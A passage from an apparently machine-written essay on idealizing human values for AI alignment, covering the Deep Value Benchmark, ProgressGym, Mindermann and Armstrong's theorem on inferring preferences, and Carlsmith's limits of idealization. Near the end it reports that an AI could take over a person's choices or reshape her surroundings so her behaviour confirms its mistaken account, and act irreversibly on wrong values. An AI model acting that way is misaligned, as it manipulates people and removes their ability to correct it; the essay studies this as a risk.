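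Mathematicians could also accept the Riemann proof without understanding it. Alpöge tried to write a readable version, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A moral argument of that length would be of little use to the chef, because his considered judgment is supposed to be one he would reach himself, and he could never finish reading the argument. Yudkowsky's "distance", the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated wish to the person today, would be very large.

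Training in reasoning probably helps with the parts of deliberation that resemble mathematics, such as working out what a principle that permits boiling lobsters implies about the treatment of dogs. It is less likely to help a model decide whether to keep the principle.

### Teaching by example

A developer who can't describe considered judgment well might instead show the model examples of it and let the model work out what they have in common. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what models learn from examples of a person's choices. In its example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even if it means a longer wait for an appointment. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant that learned what the patient values would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that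 learned only the shared specialty might recommend family doctors, including ones who explain nothing.

The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. The model reads a series of choices by one user, each between two AI tools, and in every choice a deep value goes together with a shallow preference. In one case, the user always prefers a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user, and rejects a tool that corrects its past errors and works the same way for everyone. Then the benchmark swaps the shallow features:

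| | Deep value | Shallow preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in every example | Avoids harm | Adapts to the user |
| Rejected in every example | Corrects past errors | Stays the same |
| Test option 1 | Avoids harm | Stays the same |
| Test option 2 | Corrects past errors | Adapts to the user |

The model has to predict which test option the user would choose. Predicting the first means it has followed the deep value, and predicting the second means it has followed the shallow preference.

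Ashkinaze and colleagues took six deep values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, such as keeping faith with others and making up for past wrongs. Five more, including tradition and benevolence, came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They used GPT-4o to generate shallow preferences, and paid raters helped select 20 that seemed trivial, neutral and widely applicable. They count a value as deep partly because people "want to want" it on reflection, a phrase from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. That is close to what David Lewis meant by a value, so the test has some bearing on idealization.

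Nine models gave more than 100,000 usable answers and followed the deep value in 30% of them. Guessing would have produced 50%, and every model scored below that. In further experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, or told them outright to go by the deep value:

| Model | Plain question | Reasoning first | Told to follow the deep value |
|---|---|---|---|
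| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that predicts the shallow choice isn't clearly wrong. The examples fit both explanations equally well, and some people do choose software for trivial reasons. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice that matches the value isn't always reasonable. The ambiguity also explains why more examples didn't help, since each added example supports both explanations equally. The models followed the deep value 31% of the time with the fewest examples and 30% with 40.

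With the plain question, the benchmark measures which explanation a model prefers when the evidence is neutral. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, as in the simple model of training, a 70 to 30 preference for the shallow explanation means that it is about 1.2 bits shorter. This difference is small, but no number of neutral examples would overcome it.

The last column is more worrying because the average rose only to 33% even after the instruction removed the ambiguity. The models did much better when the prompt named the values that the options expressed, so they could apparently use named values but had trouble inferring which value explained a series of choices. Asking for reasoning lowered the average to 25%, and the models' written reasoning often mentioned the surface features. People predicted the choice that matched the value in 91% of trials, but their task was easier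 because the researchers had told them which value the user held.

Larger models did not do reliably better either. Smaller models beat larger ones from the same family in three of five comparisons. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none had the long reasoning training that led to the 2026 proofs, so current models may do better.

A developer who taught idealized values by example could easily create this sort of coincidence by accident. Suppose the examples are considered judgments by moral philosophers, who tend to write formally and hedge. A model might learn that the right verdict is the one in formal, hedged prose. The developer could separate style from judgment by adding a few good judgments in blunt prose and a few bad ones in formal, hedged prose, each with a label of roughly one bit, but only after noticing that the two went together. If the coincidence is less visible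 than prose style, such as a blind spot the philosophers share, nobody may think to add examples that separate it from good judgment.

The models also followed some values more often than others. They followed tradition 51% of the time, universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) 42% of the time, and fidelity and self-improvement least often. In an exploratory analysis, they tended to follow values they rated as distinctive and unpopular. If that pattern is real, teaching a model an unusual moral view by example may be easier than teaching it ordinary decency, perhaps because an unusual view stands out more in the examples.

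### Predicting moral change

The Deep Value Benchmark tests whether a model can recognize values that people have already named. Historical texts make a harder test possible, because moral opinion has changed many times and the later opinions are on record. A method that worked out the moral judgments of 1900 using only text written by 1700 would have gone beyond the values in that text.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a collection of data, models and tests, for this purpose. They worried about value lock-in, in which an AI trained on present opinions repeats them to many users, who may then find it harder to move past the mistakes in those opinions. They wanted training methods that teach an AI how moral opinion changes, so that the AI would not prevent further change.

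Qiu, Zhang and colleagues gathered 38 GB of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. The texts contain recognizable trends. For example, the prominence of religion peaks in the 16th century, during the Reformation, and falls steeply after the 17th. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's texts. The resulting 18 historical models were meant to stand in for the people of each century.

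Each model then answered a questionnaire of 5,104 items about dilemmas, moral principles and views of the world, such as whether it is more important to be a team player than to express oneself. The answers give the model a score on each of 19 dimensions, and this list of scores represents its values. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the numbers in both lists are in the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge.

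In the prediction task, a training method moves through the centuries in order. At each one, it receives data on which answers the historical models have preferred so far and uses it to train another model. The score rewards resemblance to later centuries. Suppose there were only three centuries, and the trained model's similarities to them were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, from earliest to latest. For each century, the scoring rule takes the highest similarity from that century onwards, which is 0.9 every time, and adds these up to get 2.7. A model with the same similarities in reverse order would score 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0. In the full task, a perfect score is 45.

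Qiu, Zhang and colleagues compared lifelong methods, which train on the current century's preferences, with extrapolative methods, which first forecast a later century's preferences and then train on those. Both come in an iterative version, which continues from the previous century's model, and an independent version, which starts afresh each time. Both can use either of two standard techniques, RLHF, which first trains a reward model on the preferences, or DPO, which uses them to adjust the language model directly.

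| Method | Version | Score with RLHF | Score with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong (no forecast) | Iterative | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Lifelong (no forecast) | Independent | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Extrapolative, first order, one century ahead | Iterative | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| Extrapolative, first order, one century ahead | Independent | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Extrapolative, second order, two centuries ahead | Iterative | 18.1 | 30.1 |
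| Extrapolative, second order, two centuries ahead | Independent | 29.5 | 29.8 |

The results, which Qiu, Zhang and colleagues call exploratory, give no evidence that forecasting helps. The highest score, 31.7, went to a method that makes no forecast. With DPO, scores fell slightly as the forecasts became more ambitious. With RLHF, the second-order forecast did best, but it still scored lower than every method that used DPO. Some of the very low scores may have little to do with morality, because repeated training sometimes left a model unable to follow instructions, and a round without usable answers counted as zero.

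The forecasting method may explain why. It records a preference for one answer as +1 and for the other as −1, then continues the sequence. If one century's model rated an act less wrong than the alternative (−1) and the next century's rated it more wrong (+1), a straight line gives +3 for the following century, which is a very strong preference. The second-order method fits a curve through three centuries. If opinion turns against slavery and stays there, the sequence is −1, +1, +1. The fitted curve rises, levels off and then falls, so the formula that Qiu, Zhang and colleagues give forecasts −5 two centuries after the last of these, a strong return to accepting slavery.

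Even a good score would have been hard to interpret, because Llama 3 had been trained on an enormous amount of modern text before it was trained on any of the historical collection. Further training on 13th-century writing does not remove that knowledge. When asked how God is related to the King, the larger 13th-century model wrote that "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which reads like a modern encyclopedia rather than somebody who lives under such a king. Another modern model had also cleaned up the old texts and put them into present-day English. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues concede that their models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. The models of all nine centuries gave rather similar answers to basic moral questions.

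A method could therefore seem to predict the 19th century when its model's training text already described it. A cleaner experiment would train a model from scratch only on text from before a chosen date, but there is far less of this text, and a model trained on so little might reason too poorly for the test to be fair. The collection is also almost entirely in English, so a test using it could show at most how moral opinion developed among people who wrote in English.

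Later opinion isn't necessarily better, either. In 1600, an accurate forecast of English opinion would have included growing acceptance of the Atlantic slave trade. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues deliberately don't assume which direction is right, so the prediction task rewards a model for matching what people in later centuries believed, whatever that was. Some moral changes came from new facts and arguments, such as the testimony of people who had escaped slavery. Others came from conquest, from fashion, or from one generation dying and another with different habits replacing it. An idealization procedure is supposed to keep the influence of facts and arguments and leave out the other influences, but a record of what people came to believe doesn't show which of these changed their minds.

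The questionnaire also limits extrapolation, which can strengthen or reverse the answer to a listed question but can't add a new one. Somebody in 1700 might have projected a trend in attitudes to cruelty, but could hardly have predicted the idea that a patient must give informed consent to a medical experiment, because nobody had yet framed the issue that way. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues regard new concepts of this kind as a main force behind past moral progress and a basic challenge for any method that learns only from data. They suggest that language models might help by doing moral philosophy.

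### Short instructions and long computations

Idealized values could depend on concepts that nobody has thought of without a developer having to add much information to specify them. The Riemann hypothesis shows how this is possible. Its statement is "relatively compact", as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, yet it resisted proof for more than 160 years. A short program could have found a proof at any time since computers existed by going through every possible Lean file in order of length, running the checker on each, and stopping at the first that proves the hypothesis.

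Even with the checker included, this program is far shorter than Alpöge's 17 million lines. The proof it prints therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, although the program would almost certainly not finish before the stars burned out. Alpöge and Claude's ideas saved an immense amount of time by replacing this search with one that finished, and they added almost nothing to the description length.

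Levin's measure, which adds one bit for each doubling of the running time, makes little difference to this. If each of OpenAI's 10,000 agents had carried out a quadrillion steps a second for 88 hours, their combined steps would have added about 81 bits, about the same as ten characters of text.

The conclusions X would reach after careful thought may be similar. Reaching them might require concepts as new as informed consent once was and still add few bits to the gap. This is because X's present judgments, the facts and the procedure for deliberating together determine which concepts X would arrive at. The gap would then be short but slow to compute, and more capable models would help because they find in hours what used to take people decades.

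However, the proof search can be so short only because it has a definite test and stops when Lean accepts a file. A search for X's considered judgment needs its own test to settle which new ideas X would be right to accept and when X has thought for long enough. The phrase "having considered this carefully for a while" leaves both questions to the model. If the chef finds an argument about lobsters convincing on Tuesday but sentimental on Friday, when in a better mood, the test has to determine which reaction counts.

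## Choosing between idealizations that disagree

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a developer can't use Occam's razor to settle this without writing the test. Scientists often follow this rule, which favors the simplest of the theories that fit the evidence. A developer who applied it here would look for the simplest account of the chef that fits everything he says and does, and accept what it implies about his desires. The chef's Friday reaction would then count as a mistake if calling it one made the account simpler.

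### Separating desires from mistakes

One model divides a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner turns this reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases, lapses and limits. A planner and reward function are compatible with a person if together they produce exactly what the person does in every situation. The simplest idealization would keep the reward function and replace the planner with a perfect one.

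Earlier methods of inferring desires from behaviour usually assumed that people choose well apart from random mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong don't assume this, because many human mistakes are systematic. They also suppose that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing the person for longer can't help.

Suppose a diner orders lobster when she has only a menu in front of her, but orders soup when there is a tank of live lobsters beside her table. At least five accounts fit:

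| Account | What she wants | How she chooses | What she would order without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | Soup, to spare the lobster | Well if she can see the animal, badly if she can't | Soup every time |
| Squeamish | Lobster | Badly if she can see the animal, well if she can't | Lobster every time |
| Never wrong | Whatever she orders | Always well | What she orders now |
| Always wrong | Whatever she doesn't order | Always badly | Soup from the menu, lobster beside the tank |
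| No desires | Nothing | By a fixed habit | Anything |

The last three accounts are absurd, but a version of each fits every possible person, and all of them are short. If it takes a million bits to describe everything somebody would do, no compatible pair can be much shorter than that, because every compatible pair reproduces that behaviour. The "never wrong" pair is that description plus an instruction to award one point for each action in it. If the instruction takes 100 bits, the pair takes 1,000,100 bits, which is close to the minimum.

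The two sensible accounts in the table are exact opposites. If we reverse the forgetful diner's desires and also swap where she chooses well with where she chooses badly, we get the squeamish diner. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that a double reversal of this kind never changes the behaviour and changes the description length by only a small constant, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

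They also conjecture that a sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, partly because human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a description of behaviour already includes such details, so these details can't make a sensible pair longer than an absurd one.

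The better argument is that behaviour alone doesn't show which parts of it are mistakes. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their answers when experimenters argued with them. Suppose a person's behaviour fell into 1,000 kinds of situation, and each needed its own yes-or-no decision about whether it contains a mistake. The sensible pair would then take 1,001,000 bits, 900 more than the "never wrong" account. In the simple model of training, where each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the "never wrong" account would be 2⁹⁰⁰ times as likely.

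A short rule that identified all the mistakes would remove most of that difference. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people have looked for such a rule for thousands of years without finding one, though they accept that this failure proves nothing.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not help either. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong show that the problem remains under Levin's measure, which takes running time into account. The "no desires" account, for example, takes only slightly longer to run than the behaviour itself. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three absurd accounts in their pure form, but probably not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

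### What a pretrained model adds

People separate desires from mistakes all the time, and most would immediately dismiss the last three accounts of the diner. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about desires and mistakes not learned from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and compare the need for them to David Hume's point that nobody can work out what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

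A pretrained model was trained on millions of passages that rely on these assumptions. Novels, diaries and advice columns describe people who forgot, panicked, gave in to temptation or did something they regretted. A developer may therefore be able to replace the 1,000 separate decisions with the phrase "what she would do if she made no mistakes", which has 41 characters, or 328 bits.

The theorem allows for this. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that someone could invent a programming language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair, so they limit their result to "reasonable" languages, where basic operations such as reversing a sign take little space. A program that can consult a pretrained model is similar to one written in a language that has words for human motives. Those words make the sensible pair shorter to specify, and nobody designed them to get around the theorem.

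The absurd accounts also remain short. "What she does" has only 13 characters, so the sensible phrase is still 224 bits longer in plain text. Choosing by simplicity alone would still favor an absurd account, though by a much smaller margin than before. But a developer who writes the instruction directly doesn't have to choose by simplicity.

The written record doesn't refute the theorem either, because writing is also behaviour. If the diner writes in her diary that she wishes she had ordered the soup, then under the "never wrong" account she also wanted to write that sentence. Anyone who takes the diary as evidence of regret assumes that people usually mean what they write in diaries. A model can supply this assumption but can't prove it from the text.

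Even looking inside someone's head requires assumptions. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Opposite desires could explain her call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be trying to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

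If Alice's brain was calculating the odds from the cards, she presumably wants the money, and if it was studying Bob's manner, she presumably wants Bob. To tell the difference, an observer has to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob. Yudkowsky's AI would have to make the same kind of interpretation to discover, by inspecting Fred's mind, that he hates Steve.

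There is little direct evidence about how well pretrained models apply ordinary assumptions about mistakes. The Deep Value Benchmark is suggestive, although it tested post-trained models. These models did much better when the prompt named the relevant values, as we would expect if the choices are ambiguous and a few words can remove the ambiguity.

Ordinary assumptions also don't settle the most important question about the diner. They rule out the idea that she is always wrong, but the public is again divided, this time about what counts as a mistake. Many people who enjoy lobster would call her squeamish, while many vegetarians would call her forgetful. A model trained on text from both groups gives each answer some probability.

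### Routes to different conclusions

Most idealization procedures remove mistakes but also give people new arguments, more knowledge and better reasoning ability, any of which could change what they want. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith contrasts people with a paperclip-making robot whose goal is written in a particular slot in its program. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and check that the slot still contained the same goal. People have no such slot, and the improved person's attitudes are supposed to determine what the original person values, so nobody can use those values to check the improvement.

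The order in which people hear arguments can affect what they conclude. Suppose the chef watches a film of a lobster struggling in a pot and reads an essay arguing that strong feelings about animals are leftovers from evolution. If he sees the film first, he may become so certain that boiling lobsters is wrong that the essay looks like an excuse. If he reads the essay first, he may watch the film calmly and see no reason to stop boiling them. He considers the same material either way and makes no obvious error.

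Someone's mood on hearing an argument could also influence whether they come to trust it, which would explain the chef's change between Tuesday and Friday. A commenter in *Alignment*, the thread about Trott's proposal, includes this point, from 2008, in a list of objections to extrapolated volition.

Ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so specifying one order takes about 22 bits. "Alphabetical by title" would be an equally short instruction, but it is hard to see why the alphabet should determine what the chef values. The developer could instead simulate the chef thousands of times, with the arguments in random order each time. If the chef gave up boiling lobsters in 60% of the simulations, the developer would have found a division within one person, much like the divisions between people in described morality.

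There is also no standard way to make somebody smarter. The list in *Alignment* credits this point to Richard Ngo, who wrote that there is "no canonical way" to scale a human up. More memory, faster thinking and greater sympathy would each make the chef better at some things but might lead him to different views.

Carlsmith illustrates how far this could go with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something the original Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is "kind of like happiness", compares it to abstract jazz, and admits it probably isn't conscious. He also warns that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Joe can't tell whether this being has discovered something precious or has become an alien.

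Carlsmith also asks what an ant would want if it had full information. Perhaps someone could build an ant up into an enormously intelligent being, but that being's opinions would seem to have little authority over what is good for ants. It isn't obvious why the human case is different.

Philosophers had raised similar doubts about ideal advisors. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel questioned whether one advisor could fully appreciate all the lives a person might lead. Someone who has been a film star, for example, can no longer find out what village life is like for a person who has known nothing else. If the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, it is unclear how they can compare them all at the end.

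Connie Rosati doubted that a fully informed self would have authority over the real person even if it existed. In a review of her 1995 article, Norlin (1995) explains that the accounts she attacks require a person to understand, intellectually and imaginatively, the ways their life could go. Rosati answers that what is good for someone must connect with what they care about. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) describes Rosati's concern that people can have ideals that conflict with their present motives, and that becoming fully informed would change them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can count among their motives. This covers the case of a shy man who wants to become bolder, but leaves open how much weight his wish should have against his shyness.

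David Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) raised a more basic problem. We have an obvious reason to prefer good conditions for reading a clock, because the time doesn't depend on who is looking and good conditions make people more likely to get it right. But many philosophers who idealize believe that a person's reactions determine what is valuable. They can't say that ideal conditions help people detect a value that was already there, so they need another reason to ignore people's actual reactions. Sobel argued that they have one. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again observing that these philosophers rarely let all of people's actual responses count.

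As a partial answer, Carlsmith suggests that more information prevents practical mistakes, such as drinking petrol because you think it is gin. But information alone doesn't determine whether the chef should trust his sympathy for the lobster or his calm afterwards. Enoch's objection means that a developer can't rely on an independent fact to decide which conditions are ideal, though it isn't a reason to stop idealizing.

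Even if each person had a single idealized answer, people's answers might differ. In a later essay quoted in *Alignment*, Carlsmith grants that people share genes, brain structures and ways of growing up, but says nobody has shown that these are enough to make their values converge. Small differences could become large when people have more power. For example, a man who cares mainly about pleasure and a woman who cares mainly about achievement can both support hospitals and schools today. But if each could redesign a galaxy, he might fill it with beings in bliss and she with beings struggling to finish great works.

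### Letting people choose their own procedure

Yudkowsky's definition of extrapolated volition lets people influence how the extrapolation works, which seems to spare the developer from choosing between idealizations. Carlsmith considers two versions of this idea.

One version uses people's present preferences about how to improve themselves. These preferences can conflict like any others. The chef may want to become both more logical and more compassionate, without any view about which matters more. The approach also gives preferences about preferences a special status that is hard to justify. If a woman wants her colleague to fail but wishes she didn't, most people would favor the wish, yet both are only her desires. And if present preferences about improvement are final, a person can't discover that those preferences were mistaken. For example, someone who now wants to reflect only on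 approved religious books would never have the chance to regret that restriction.

The other version uses the procedure that people would choose after going through it. This test is circular, and almost anything can pass it. A brainwasher could make the victim grateful for the brainwashing. Carlsmith's milder example is a novel that turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods. An altruist would see the novel as a danger before reading it and as a revelation afterwards. The readers' approval can't show which view is right, because the novel produced that approval.

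Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because one can always add more. If ten copies of a person thought for a thousand years, with another ten copies reviewing each step, one could still ask for a hundred copies or a million years. Carlsmith compares this to a game in which players try to name the largest number.

### Stopping early and accepting good enough

These objections might not matter if different idealization procedures reach roughly the same conclusions. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but gives no strong reason to expect it, and neither do the other sources that raise the objections.

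A commenter in *Alignment* gave a more modest reply, guessing that extrapolation is fairly stable at first even if it has no definite limit. The commenter's example of a moderate extrapolation was someone twice as smart, thinking for ten times as long with ten times as much information. The commenter compared this to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small hollows in its floor. Everyone who walks downhill reaches the valley, but a search for the lowest point can end in any of the hollows, so the developer should stop while the direction is still clear.

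This fits familiar cases. A few more facts and a night's sleep improve most people's decisions, and few people worry about which facts they learned first. But the idea is only a guess, and the film and the essay show that even two arguments may be enough to produce different outcomes. Researchers could test it by simulating the same person's deliberation with different orders and moods, and measuring how quickly the conclusions diverge as the deliberation gets longer. Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a model may give every simulated person the same conventional answer.

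The commenter also suggested using evolutionary fitness to break ties when people's values conflict. That rule takes very few bits to write, but Mindermann and Armstrong say that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. For example, a couple who decide not to have children aren't mistaken about what they want.

Another way to limit the damage is to make modest improvements in which each version of a person approves the next, as a commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed. People could begin with changes that almost anyone would welcome, such as removing the threat of extinction, and leave the difficult questions to later, wiser versions of themselves. The commenter conceded that even the early steps involve value judgments and can change the balance of power between people and between one person's conflicting desires.

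The remaining reply is to accept that there is no single answer. A commenter in *Alignment* argued that there are many possible worlds people would love compared with the present one, and that choosing one at random would be a very good result. Carlsmith makes a similar point about choices that all plausible versions of a person would reject. His idealized selves might disagree about a great deal, but few would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing that would still be a mistake for him.

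An AI could run many idealization procedures and act only where they agree, which extends Yudkowsky's idea of acting where people's wishes cohere. Such an AI would avoid the brick-eating future but might do nothing about lobsters. The result also depends on which procedures it runs. As Arbital points out, even people confused about morality can rule out "pick whatever procedure leads to the most paperclips". They would find it harder to agree on whether to include a procedure that distrusts all strong emotions.

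### Ten bits without a source

Suppose a developer has narrowed the choice to 1,000 procedures that the pretrained model understands. Picking one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, the same as making ten yes-or-no decisions. These might include whether to count vivid imagination as knowledge, whether to include the dead, and whether to allow the influence of a religious revival. A hundred such decisions would take only 100 bits, fewer than the 208 bits in the adapter that improved a model's school mathematics.

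Running all 1,000 procedures instead of choosing one would not reduce complexity under Levin's measure, because 1,000 times as much computation also adds about 10 bits. The developer would then still need a rule for the cases where the procedures disagree.

The choice of procedure fits into ten bits, but researchers can't get these bits by asking people, because nobody already knows the answer. A complete record of what Nigerians think about a thousand moral questions might take many thousands of bits, but researchers can collect it by asking Nigerians, and they can check a disputed entry by asking again.

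Choosing an idealization procedure also differs from finding the code for a safe. A thief can find a ten-bit code by trying all 1,024 possibilities, because the wrong ones leave the door shut. But nearly every idealization procedure might seem to work, because each could produce people who are satisfied with it and think the others went wrong.

A pretrained model can generate descriptions of the procedures philosophers have recommended and of what the public thinks of them. These descriptions are also described morality. They may well contain good advice, but adopting the most popular procedure is itself a choice, and its popularity doesn't show that it is right.

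People can also supply the missing bits by deciding. No fact about roads determined whether British drivers should drive on the left, but once people had settled on a side, everyone could look it up. Carlsmith favours something like this for a person's own values. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply refuse to follow that self. A group is harder because its members first have to agree on how to decide. Lobsters and vegetarians may also have a great deal to lose from the choice of procedure, whereas driving on the left works about as well as driving on the right.

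How much value a wrong choice loses depends on whether value is fragile, meaning that a small error in specifying it can lose nearly everything. Suppose one of the 1,000 procedures is the right one and the developer picks at random. If all the others lead to worthless futures, the developer can expect 0.1% of the possible value. If 900 of the procedures achieve 90% of it and the other 100 achieve none, the developer can expect 81%, even though choosing a procedure takes ten bits in both cases.

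The hope that many outcomes are good enough is therefore hard to combine with the strongest version of fragility. The two are compatible if only a few requirements are fragile and nearly all reasonable procedures preserve them. One such requirement might be that somebody is conscious to enjoy the good life. But galaxy Joe's mirror machines are not conscious, and he arrived at them by a procedure that sounded reasonable at the start. He would see no loss of value in the result, although the original Joe would think almost everything of value was gone.

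Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to describe the worst case. If an AI can't rule out any reward function, then every policy it could choose loses at least half as much as it is possible to lose under some reward function. The theorem covers absurd reward functions too, so it doesn't predict how much a sensible developer would lose. But it does show that such an AI can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy that is nearly right under every reward function.

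A confident AI could also act on a mistaken account of people in ways that hide the mistake. If it thought the diner was squeamish, it might remove the tanks from restaurants, and if it thought she was forgetful, it might put a tank beside every table. Either way, her orders would soon become consistent and seem to confirm its account. Mindermann and Armstrong show that an AI that maximizes an imperfectly rational person's reward can always do better by taking over that person's choices. Their model does not yet include the value of making one's own decisions.

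A wrong choice does less harm if people can still reverse it. In an Arbital example, ancient Greeks tell a superintelligence to promote the virtues they admire, including a glorious death in battle. Later Greeks could correct this only if the AI had left them alive and free to argue. A developer who doesn't know which idealization procedure is right can delay irreversible actions and use the AI for tasks on which the procedures agree. But delay can also do harm, because practices that may be wrong, such as boiling lobsters, continue in the meantime.
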